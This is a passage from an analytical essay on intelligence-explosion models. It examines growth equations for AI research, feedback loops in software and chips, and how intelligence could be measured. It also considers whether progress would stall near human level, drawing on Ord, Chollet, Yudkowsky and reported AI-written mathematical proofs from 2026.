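According to Ord, Jones holds that λ cannot exceed 1 because adding researchers leads to duplication. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. In their supplement, Chan and colleagues describe λ as "returns to scale", which permits such a value, but they give no reason for it there. In their main text, they warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, which would lower λ.

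One likely explanation is that the data can't separate λ from β. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers to measure research effort. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they assumed that quality had improved at a constant pace. When effort and software both grow at steady rates, the data determine only r, the ratio of software's growth rate to that of effort. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit such data as well as 1.40 with 1.01. Both pairs have a ratio of 1.39, but λ − β is half as large for the first pair, so the singularity comes after 33 months instead of 16.65. With λ set to 1, the highest value that Jones's account allows, the same ratio gives 23 months.

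The estimate of λ may also include the effect of computing power for experiments, which grew rapidly in the same years. If that growth was partly responsible for the progress in software, an equation whose only input is research labour will overestimate λ. Chan and colleagues raise this as a reason why the published estimates of r may be too high. In that case the ratio is wrong as well as the speed, and a model with fixed hardware would be using a value from a period when hardware was growing rapidly.

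Researchers may also become more productive as their field grows, through specialisation for example, but none of these works argues that this happens in AI. For now, the 16.65 months are best treated as a worked example of the equation. The condition that r be above 1 is more secure, since it requires only the ratio. Whether it holds in practice still depends on how quickly returns diminish, whether AI and computing power can replace the other inputs to research, and what an "efficient" AI researcher is worth.

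### Software, chip technology and chip production

Holding hardware fixed isolates one of several feedback loops. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three, which differ in which work AI has to take over and in how long an improvement takes to lead to better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else in AI besides hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of chip designers such as NVIDIA, chip manufacturers such as TSMC and makers of chip-manufacturing machines such as ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips, which requires them to mine the materials and build and run the factories.

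| Loop | Main delay | Rough chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new system: about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and making the chips: many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% |

The chances are judgements that Forethought calls very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They increase down the table because the returns appear to be better for hardware. Historically, each doubling of total spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The figure for the loop should be lower than five, because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are now closer to their physical limits. Forethought still thinks it is probably above one.

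Chip production works by a different mechanism, which Jones's equation doesn't describe. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, then twice as many robots build twice as many new ones in the same time, so growth is exponential (p = 1) even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth faster than exponential, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than the robots improve. This loop therefore starts at the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth, whereas a software loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of research to reach it. The argument requires robots that can do all of the physical work, and Forethought notes that progress in robotics has been relatively slow compared with other areas of AI.

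For this reason Forethought expects AI to automate software first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can study their own staff at work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices. Even if AI automated both at once, the software feedback loop could run several times before the first new chips arrived, because its delays are short.

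The loops' effects also add up, since the earlier loops keep running when the later ones start. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three. So an intelligence explosion is still possible if the software loop dies out. Progress could slow down after AI takes over software research, then speed up years later once robots are working in chip factories.

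### Fields that speed each other up

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek examine such combinations in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). They model technology as a network of research fields rather than a single stock, so progress in one field can help research in another. Chan and colleagues report that the paper gives conditions under which quantities such as automated research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time.

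We can work out the basic effect from two copies of Jones's equation, one for software efficiency A and one for the performance H of a fixed number of chips. AI does the research in both fields, with a fixed share of its labour in each. Better chips and better software both allow more AI researchers to run, so the workforce is proportional to H times A. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1 in both fields, each has an r of 0.6.

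If only the software improves, its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When A doubles, the workforce doubles and research goes 1.52 times as fast, but the next improvement is twice as hard, so the growth rate falls by 24%. If the chips improve at the same rate, the workforce quadruples when A and H both double. Research in each field then goes 2.30 times as fast but is only twice as hard, so both growth rates rise by 15%. They rise again with each further pair of doublings, and A and H reach infinity at the same finite time.

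In this two-field case, an explosion occurs if the two values of r add up to more than 1, even if neither is above 1 by itself. A model of software alone can therefore fail to predict an explosion that depends on both fields. But the sum leaves out delays. Better chips reach the workforce only after factories have made them, so their benefit to software would come many months late.

The two equations also assume that AI does all of the research in both fields. Davidson and his co-authors consider cases where some tasks are hard to automate and find, according to Chan and colleagues, that an explosion is still possible in principle, provided automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. The speed required depends on which tasks people still have to do and how much those tasks slow down the rest. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on either.

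## Can intelligence be treated as one quantity?

The A in these models has stood for different things. Solomonoff used the computing power that a dollar buys, the recent models use software efficiency, and Bostrom's fraction contains intelligence itself. Computing power and efficiency have units that different people can check. To put intelligence into an equation, a modeller first needs an ordering that determines which of any two systems is more intelligent, and then a scale that turns the ordering into numbers. Ord observes that many people recognise the disagreement about ordering, but far fewer have noticed the problem of scale.

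### Ability, results or learning?

Suppose one AI system scores 90% on programming tests and 40% on planning tests, and another scores 60% and 80%. With equal weights, the second system leads by 70 to 65. If programming counts for 70% of the total, the first leads by 75 to 66. Any index that combines benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, needs such weights, and researchers have no agreed way to choose them.

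Yudkowsky proposed a measure that doesn't start from a list of abilities. His 2008 post *Optimization* defines the power of a system by the results it gets. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's own preferences, and work out what fraction are at least as good as the one it achieved. A system that gets the second-best outcome out of eight has hit a target that covers a quarter of the possibilities. Each halving of the target counts as one bit, so this is 2 bits of optimisation power, and hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits. (Bostrom uses the same phrase for the effort that goes into improving a system.)

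A high score doesn't always mean the task was hard. In the comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two outputs qualify, so the score for success is 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, although a programmer would find the second task much harder.

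Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to a mind that sees the pattern at once. A system that guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the measure but makes it less useful for modelling AI research, because a modeller needs to know how hard the problems are for the AI systems that will work on them, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

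Another commenter noted that a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account gains far more optimisation power than Einstein. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggests dividing the bits of optimisation power by the resources used, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition brings back the problem of weights, because someone has to choose the domains and decide how much each one counts. Yudkowsky also accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

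The AI researcher François Chollet also divides by resources, but he measures learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same experience, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill is only the output of intelligence, since unlimited practice can make a system highly skilled even if it generalises badly.

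Chollet's measure can therefore rank a less able system above a more able one. A chess program that plays like a grandmaster after 50 million games may be less intelligent, in his sense, than one that plays like a good amateur after 100. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way to show intelligence.

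Present ability seems the better starting point for a model of recursive self-improvement. A system that learned AI research from an enormous amount of data can do it just as well as one that learned from a little. Chollet's kind of intelligence would matter more if the research moved on to problems unlike any in the training data.

### Same ranking, different numbers

Ord uses chess to show that a ranking isn't enough, even when hardly anyone disputes it. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Here is an imaginary program that gains 400 points every ten years.

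| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating a player rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

Progress is linear in the rating and exponential in the odds, and Ord finds it unclear which description is better. The choice affects Yudkowsky's chess evidence, where linear gains in rating looked like a poor return on exponential growth in computing power. In terms of odds, though, every doubling of computing power multiplies a program's strength by the same factor. (Neither column shows whether a better chess program would be any better at designing chess programs, which is what a feedback loop needs.)

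The same thing happens with any quantity A and its logarithm, B = log A. If dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k. A grows exponentially and B grows linearly, although both describe the same systems on the same dates. The growth exponent p is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

Some changes of scale are milder. If C is A raised to a positive power m, the exponent for C is

1 + (p − 1)/m

With p = 2, measuring A squared instead of A lowers the exponent to 1.5. But switching to a power of A never moves the exponent across 1, the threshold between slower and faster than exponential growth. Switching to a logarithm does not preserve this threshold.

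Optimisation power has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky first expresses it as an improbability, then says that readers can take the logarithm "if you prefer". A system that goes from hitting one-in-a-thousand targets to one-in-a-million targets becomes a thousand times as powerful by the first measure and twice as powerful by the second.

Both versions use only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three counts the same whether it's nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that takes such differences into account, but doesn't reach a solution, because numerical preferences have no natural zero or unit. Measuring everything from the worst possible outcome avoids this problem, but then adding an imaginary disaster with no chance of happening can make the measured power arbitrarily low.

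### What a change of scale leaves alone

A finite-time singularity is more robust to a change of measure. If A goes to infinity on some date, log A does too, because log A grows without bound whenever A does. Ord calls two measures similar when each grows without bound whenever the other does, so if one has a singularity, the other must have one as well.

The same isn't true of super-exponential growth:

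| Growth of A | Growth of B = log A | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Linear | Neither |
| Double exponential | Exponential | Neither |
| A = 1/(1 − t) | B = −log(1 − t) | Both, at t = 1 |

In the middle row, A grows super-exponentially while B grows at a constant percentage rate. Moravec's model is an example of the bottom row because it treats knowledge as the logarithm of computer speed, so both become infinite at the same time.

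A singularity can nevertheless be very hard to see on a logarithmic scale. In the bottom row, B is only 4.6 at t = 0.99, when A is 100. The percentage growth rate of B falls until t = 0.63, so somebody who measured only B would see growth slow for more than half of the time to the singularity.

Hardly any modeller believes in the infinity that remains in these models after a change of scale. Even the milder claim that progress "speeds up" depends on the scale, since a constant yearly gain in B is a growing yearly gain in A.

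Comparisons of time do not have this problem. If AI reaches in one year a level that human researchers alone would have taken ten years to reach, that is true on every scale that ranks levels of intelligence in the same order. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by this kind of comparison, so their definition doesn't need a numerical scale of intelligence, though anyone applying it has to estimate how fast progress would otherwise have been.

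### Scores that stop at 100%

Two measures are not similar in Ord's sense if one can go to infinity while the other stops at a finite value. His example compares accuracy with the average time between failures. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Accuracy | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
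| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column exactly fits dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2 and has a finite-time singularity in month 10, even though the example has no feedback. The only change in month 10 is that the system stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, which comes from the way physicists measure something. A 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

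The best-known example of such a measure in AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. Ord thinks it is somewhat like a time between failures. In the simplest case, a system that makes a fatal mistake at random about once every ten hours' worth of work completes a seven-hour task about half the time. Halving the rate of these mistakes doubles the horizon, and eliminating them makes it infinite.

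A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, however long the task. These are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The system might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing. So if the horizon starts to grow faster than exponentially, one possible reason is that errors on a limited range of tasks are approaching zero. Ord also thinks a rising horizon is unlikely to drive a real singularity by itself, because it measures how long a system can keep working, whereas a singularity requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last.

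A ceiling on test scores can also make progress look slower than it is. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, charts yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The gains shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns and evidence against an intelligence explosion.

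But no system can score above 100% on MMLU, so the yearly gains must eventually shrink, however fast AI improves. A system that starts at 80% and halves its errors every year would score 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%, with each gain half the last. El Louadi's two figures fit a steady rate of progress in which the best systems started at about 48% and removed 31% of their remaining errors every year. Returns to research may still have diminished, since spending grew almost fivefold, but the shrinking gains on MMLU are very weak evidence of that.

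### Efficiency in place of intelligence

Most of the recent models avoid these problems by tracking efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Measuring efficiency requires judging only whether two systems are equally capable, not how much more capable one is than the other. The scale is also natural, because doubling efficiency halves the computing power needed, whatever intelligence is.

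Even so, the answer depends on the level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that efficiency in the main phase of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small systems and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over four years, these rates compound to a factor of about 5 for small systems and 39 for the largest. A model with a single A has to use one of these rates or a value between them.

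Ord's larger point is that efficiency differs from intelligence. A 700-fold efficiency improvement makes a system at the level of GPT-2 far cheaper to train, but no more intelligent. In the equation L = CA, a higher A means more AI researchers, but not cleverer ones. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and says there "remains an important gap" where a model of an actual intelligence explosion should be.

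He also argues that the efficiency models give something like a lower bound. At every point the AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of more efficient, and the best plan presumably involves some of both. Having this extra option can't make the best plan worse, so if efficiency alone is enough for an explosion, efficiency and intelligence together should be too.

The logic is good, but the bound is only as reliable as the model behind it. If the model overestimates what a huge workforce can do in parallel, progress could be slower than the supposed minimum. The bound also covers only the amount of research labour, which may not translate into every kind of ability. Ord himself doubts that unlimited computing power would let today's methods succeed in areas where no program can score the answers, because much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers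 a computer can check. Efficiency could in principle grow without limit while AI remained worse than people at some things.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues build that possibility into a model by splitting capability in two. Narrow capabilities help to improve AI algorithms, while broad capabilities raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency doesn't involve the broad ones. AI's ability to improve AI could therefore accelerate while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly. This is a formal version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

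Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency, and on whether that gain shrinks. Suppose the total elasticity of the loop is 1.3, so that each 1% rise in efficiency increases efficiency's percentage growth rate by about 0.3%. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency raises broad capabilities by some percentage, and that this percentage shrinks by 0.5% of its value each time. After a tenfold rise in efficiency, efficiency is growing twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only 63% as fast as they were.

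Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the benefit might shrink because scaling up present methods may not be enough to surpass people in some practical areas if the necessary data are scarce. It could be enough for improving algorithms, since computers already beat people at many well-defined problems of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and that it would probably extend to mathematics, software and other work that is easy to check. New results in mathematics and new materials might then arrive quickly while messier fields hardly sped up.

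They also call the clean split a strong simplification. A system built to do well on research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That discovery could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress, and the model cannot predict such a change.

### When one number is enough

Economists add up things as different as haircuts and steel by weighting them by price. The total, GDP, is useful for many purposes even though output is not a single substance. Cunningham and colleagues note that one could treat broad capabilities similarly and define them by their economic value, which settles both the weights and the scale. The resulting number would be a reasonable guide to AI's effect on the economy, but possibly a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

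When capability is only an intermediate step in the feedback loop, the scale used to measure it doesn't matter. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, and each point must raise research productivity by the 15% mentioned earlier for the loop to sustain itself. If Epoch multiplied all its scores by ten, the same doubling would add 45 points and each point would have to raise productivity by only about a tenth as much, so the loop would be exactly as strong. Cunningham and colleagues think researchers may be able to measure the effect of better AI on research without fully understanding what capability is.

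This still assumes that two systems with the same score are equally helpful to researchers. That is reasonable when abilities rise together. If one system scores 60% on programming and 50% on planning, and its successor scores 80% and 70%, the successor is ahead with any positive weights, so combining the two scores into an index loses little. The weights can matter a great deal when abilities diverge, as the first pair of systems in this section showed. Automated AI research could cause that kind of divergence, because developers would have the most reason to improve the few abilities that speed up their own work. An index that accurately predicted research productivity before automation might then need new weights.

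## Would progress stop at or near the human level?

One obstacle Chalmers listed was an upper limit to intelligence near the human level. People who expect such a limit give different reasons. Perhaps a system that learns from human work can only match the people it learns from. Perhaps intelligence depends so heavily on a body and a culture that a better brain achieves little by itself. Training might stall on tasks whose answers nobody can check, or physics might impose a limit. Each reason needs a separate answer, because evidence against one may not count against the others.

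### Learning from human examples

A language model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote. The better its predictions, the more its output resembles theirs, mistakes included. The text contains no examples of work beyond what the best people have done, so a system that did nothing but predict might well level off there. (It could still beat any one person overall, since nobody has mastered every subject in the data.)

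In Go, programs got past this limit by learning without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero took three days to become far better than any human player.

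Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won, regardless of the players' skill. The program can try a move no person has played and find out whether it leads to wins. Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In those fields, this training starts from what the model learned from human examples, but it isn't limited to their level.

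### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

Chollet made a deeper objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone does little for the whole, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output if nothing else changes. As examples, he said that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, which they don't.

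On this view, it takes a civilisation to build an AI smarter than a person, and no single AI could build one smarter than itself. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years. Chollet says this loop has produced only linear progress and that better brains won't change that.

Yudkowsky replies that the limits of human ability are a poor guide to the limits of intelligence. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so even the greatest scientists cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that no human could. Similarly, no person could have worked out all of Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did.

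Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it was not a promising sign when someone cited it to establish anything useful about the limits of AI.

Yudkowsky explains why with a coin that may be biased. One method of predicting it gives heads a 73% chance on every toss. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the true chance is 73%, the fixed guess does better at first, but Laplace's rule is about as good after a couple of hundred tosses. If the true chance is 7%, the estimate from Laplace's rule moves toward 7% while the fixed guess stays at 73%. A person is more general still, and will also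 notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the theorem would apply and none of these methods would beat chance. But the real world is full of patterns, so some methods work on far more of its problems than others.

He accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can deal with a new environment. It doesn't follow that it needs a lot, and an AI that took three days to master an octopus's body would hardly be held back by it. He also broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent decades, but blames human bureaucracies, which is a judgement that he doesn't defend in the reply. (World economic output, he points out, has grown exponentially.)

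I think the comparison with chimpanzees is the right answer to the argument from high IQs. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker answer to the argument from environment, because it could produce all the experience it needed by playing against itself, like the chess programs in the reply to Benthall. An AI that studies the outside world can't do that. So Chollet's argument may help explain how fast AI can progress and what it needs besides intelligence, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is at the human level.

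### Mathematics in late 2026

Since September 2026, AI companies have published a series of AI-written proofs of statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The first was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Li and colleagues, it proves that the equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It leaves open what happens without the force.

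On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 further problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have fully solved about 6% of them. The other 94% aren't evidence of a human-level limit, because people hadn't solved those problems either.

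Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs show that the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

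A day later, OpenAI claimed that the best possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected proving any lower limit on the steps above n² to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

Most of the confidence that these results are correct comes from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step of a proof. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, after someone found a sign error. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture has passed three independent checking programs, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old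 Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician had checked it.

Other claims are less certain. OpenAI says it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. Anthropic has also published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Avances matemáticos de ayer y hoy* (Alvy, 2026) describes that proof as clear to some and obscure to others.

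Even if many of these proofs turn out to be wrong, the rest would refute the first objection for mathematics. The systems learned from human writing, and no human writing contained these proofs. They also count against part of Chollet's argument. Mathematicians had the same books and the same culture to draw on, and bodies as well, but did not find the proofs. (Chollet could reasonably answer that the systems relied on centuries of mathematics that civilisation had accumulated.)

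AI may have produced the proofs without having better ideas than the best mathematicians. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, attributes the results to incredible persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A system could have both advantages even if each step in its reasoning were one that a good mathematician might take. But Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which sounds more like a new tool than a collection of lucky connections.

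### Tasks without checkable answers

Patel claims that in every field where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times, including programming contests, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. The claim doesn't cover tasks such as writing a history of the French Revolution, drafting a peace treaty or choosing a research topic, because no program can check whether the result is good. If developers use human ratings instead, the system learns to produce what the raters approve of, and may never learn to do anything whose merit they can't recognise. Superhuman mathematics is not evidence against a ceiling of this kind, which Ord considers possible even with unlimited computing power.

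One reply is that judging is often easier than doing. Many people can recognise a good joke without being able to write one, so a system could learn from them to be funnier than they are. Their judgement would still limit the system, but at a level above their own ability.

Another reply is that people can judge the results of work they don't understand. To explain how a smarter mind's plans could look like magic, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person wouldn't recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But the same person would notice when the house got cooler. A system that learned from results could therefore go beyond what its judges understood. It would have to wait an hour or so for the result with the house, and perhaps 30 years with the treaty.

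Mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments. David Turturian, a recent graduate, used an Anthropic model to settle a conjecture that Aaronson had helped formulate. Aaronson said he considered the proof correct, although he didn't fully understand it. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* also reports that the head of Turturian's company said physics is different, because experiments have to confirm what a computer works out.

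Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the right one. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the written paper allows division. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a similar problem with Navier–Stokes. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a different solution.

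For recursive self-improvement, the question is whether AI research resembles mathematics. Patel thinks it does, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a model better. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Noahpinion also cites, reads OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Li and colleagues cite a September report in which OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI activity for every human working day but still described human steering as important.

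Both could be right. A program can measure whether a new training method is faster, but it can't as easily decide which of a hundred methods should get the next month's computing power. Even if AI gets no better than people at that kind of choice, it could still be far better than them at the work that can be measured.

We should also be careful about inferring a ceiling from individual failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't rule out outstanding general intelligence. Excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't establish broad ability either. So an AI that proves Valiant's conjecture could still judge research projects poorly, and one silly mistake wouldn't be enough to tell whether it does.

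### Many workers of human quality

If no AI researcher could ever be better than the best human one, the growth models from economics would hardly change, because in those models better software means more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones.

Speed could increase as well. Patel estimates that present systems work about ten times as fast as people. Because they also work nights and weekends, he calculates that each one would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. (Working ten times as fast for 168 hours a week, against a person's 40, would make it 42 times.) At his rate, a million AI researchers of human quality would do the work of about 50 million people.

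Chollet's own argument makes this possibility more plausible. If most problem-solving ability lies in tools and culture, a civilisation can keep getting better at solving problems even if individual minds have a fixed limit. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, meaning an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human-level AIs doing research could keep adding to techne, and much faster than people have.

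More workers don't always make up for a lack of quality, though. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which wouldn't restrict AI systems in the same way. That may be right, but if AI researchers worked together as badly as those players did, a million of them might never find an idea that one better researcher would have. Naam argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

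Research would also speed up by less than thinking does. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology, progress in AI might be 50 times as fast. A cap on the quality of thinking therefore rules out the machines Good had in mind, but not a huge increase in the amount of research.

### Where a ceiling might lie

The number and speed of AI researchers have limits too. Ord lists several places where progress could stop. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game if the other side started with enough of an advantage, and couldn't predict a sufficiently chaotic system. Resources are also limited, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short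 of the best possible algorithm. The available data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. The first AI in the series may also have a flaw that makes the whole process stall early.

It would be an odd coincidence if the physical limits were close to the best that evolution has reached. Natural selection made human brains through small changes to earlier brains, and Yudkowsky points out that it never made an animal with steel bones or wheels, although engineers routinely use both. But if the limit came from data, a ceiling near the human level would not be surprising on tasks where computers can't check the answers, because most of the data come from people.

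Ord adds that an explosion may stop well below the limits of intelligence. The resulting AI might be neither perfectly rational nor all-knowing, though people who study what would happen afterwards sometimes assume otherwise. Explosions that start from different systems might also end at different levels.

### A ceiling in the equation

Ord puts a ceiling into the growth equation by subtracting a second term:

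dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

Here f(A) is the feedback that drives growth, and g(A) is a drag. The drag starts near zero and rises until it equals f(A), at which point growth stops. It could represent a shortage of remaining improvements, or the difficulty of running a larger, more complicated system.

Take f(A) = A², the earlier example with p = 2, in which A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = 1. To put a ceiling at some level K, let

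g(A) = A²(A − 1)/(K − 1)

This drag is zero when A is 1 and equals f(A) when A is K. The equation is then

dA/dt = A²(K − A)/(K − 1)

All versions start at the same level and the same speed, whatever K is.

| Time t | A with no ceiling | A with a ceiling at 1,000 | A with a ceiling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 75 | 1.91 |
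| 1.1 | No value | 1,000 | 1.94 |

With the ceiling at 1,000, the uncapped equation stays within 10% of the true level until t = 0.97, by which time A has risen about 35-fold. With the ceiling at 2, the uncapped equation is already 10% too high at t = 0.35, when A is about 1.39. (These figures depend on the drag. If it stayed near zero until A was almost at the ceiling, the uncapped equation would be accurate for longer.)

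The two ceilings also produce different kinds of growth. When the ceiling is 1,000, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches 500, where it is 250 times the initial rate. That is an intelligence explosion by most definitions, even though A stays finite. When the ceiling is 2, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. The feedback term is A² in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ceiling.

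An observer at t = 0.1 would have little chance of working out K, because the three values of A are within 1% of each other. The models can't provide K either. In Jones's equation, as Ord points out, diminishing returns work the same way at every scale, so they can slow growth but never stop it. A modeller who wants a ceiling has to add one and choose its level, as Forethought did for software efficiency. Evidence for that level has to come from outside the model, such as from the physics of computing or AI's performance on tasks that no computer can check.

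## Do diminishing returns cancel the feedback?

Progress can slow even far from any ceiling, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and the remaining problems are harder. Critics such as Thorstad see this as a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

In the growth models, progress can speed up despite diminishing returns, as long as each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. The returns ratio r can therefore be above 1 even when β is above 0. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough to show whether progress will speed up without an estimate of how much harder they are getting.

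### Chips, crops and drugs

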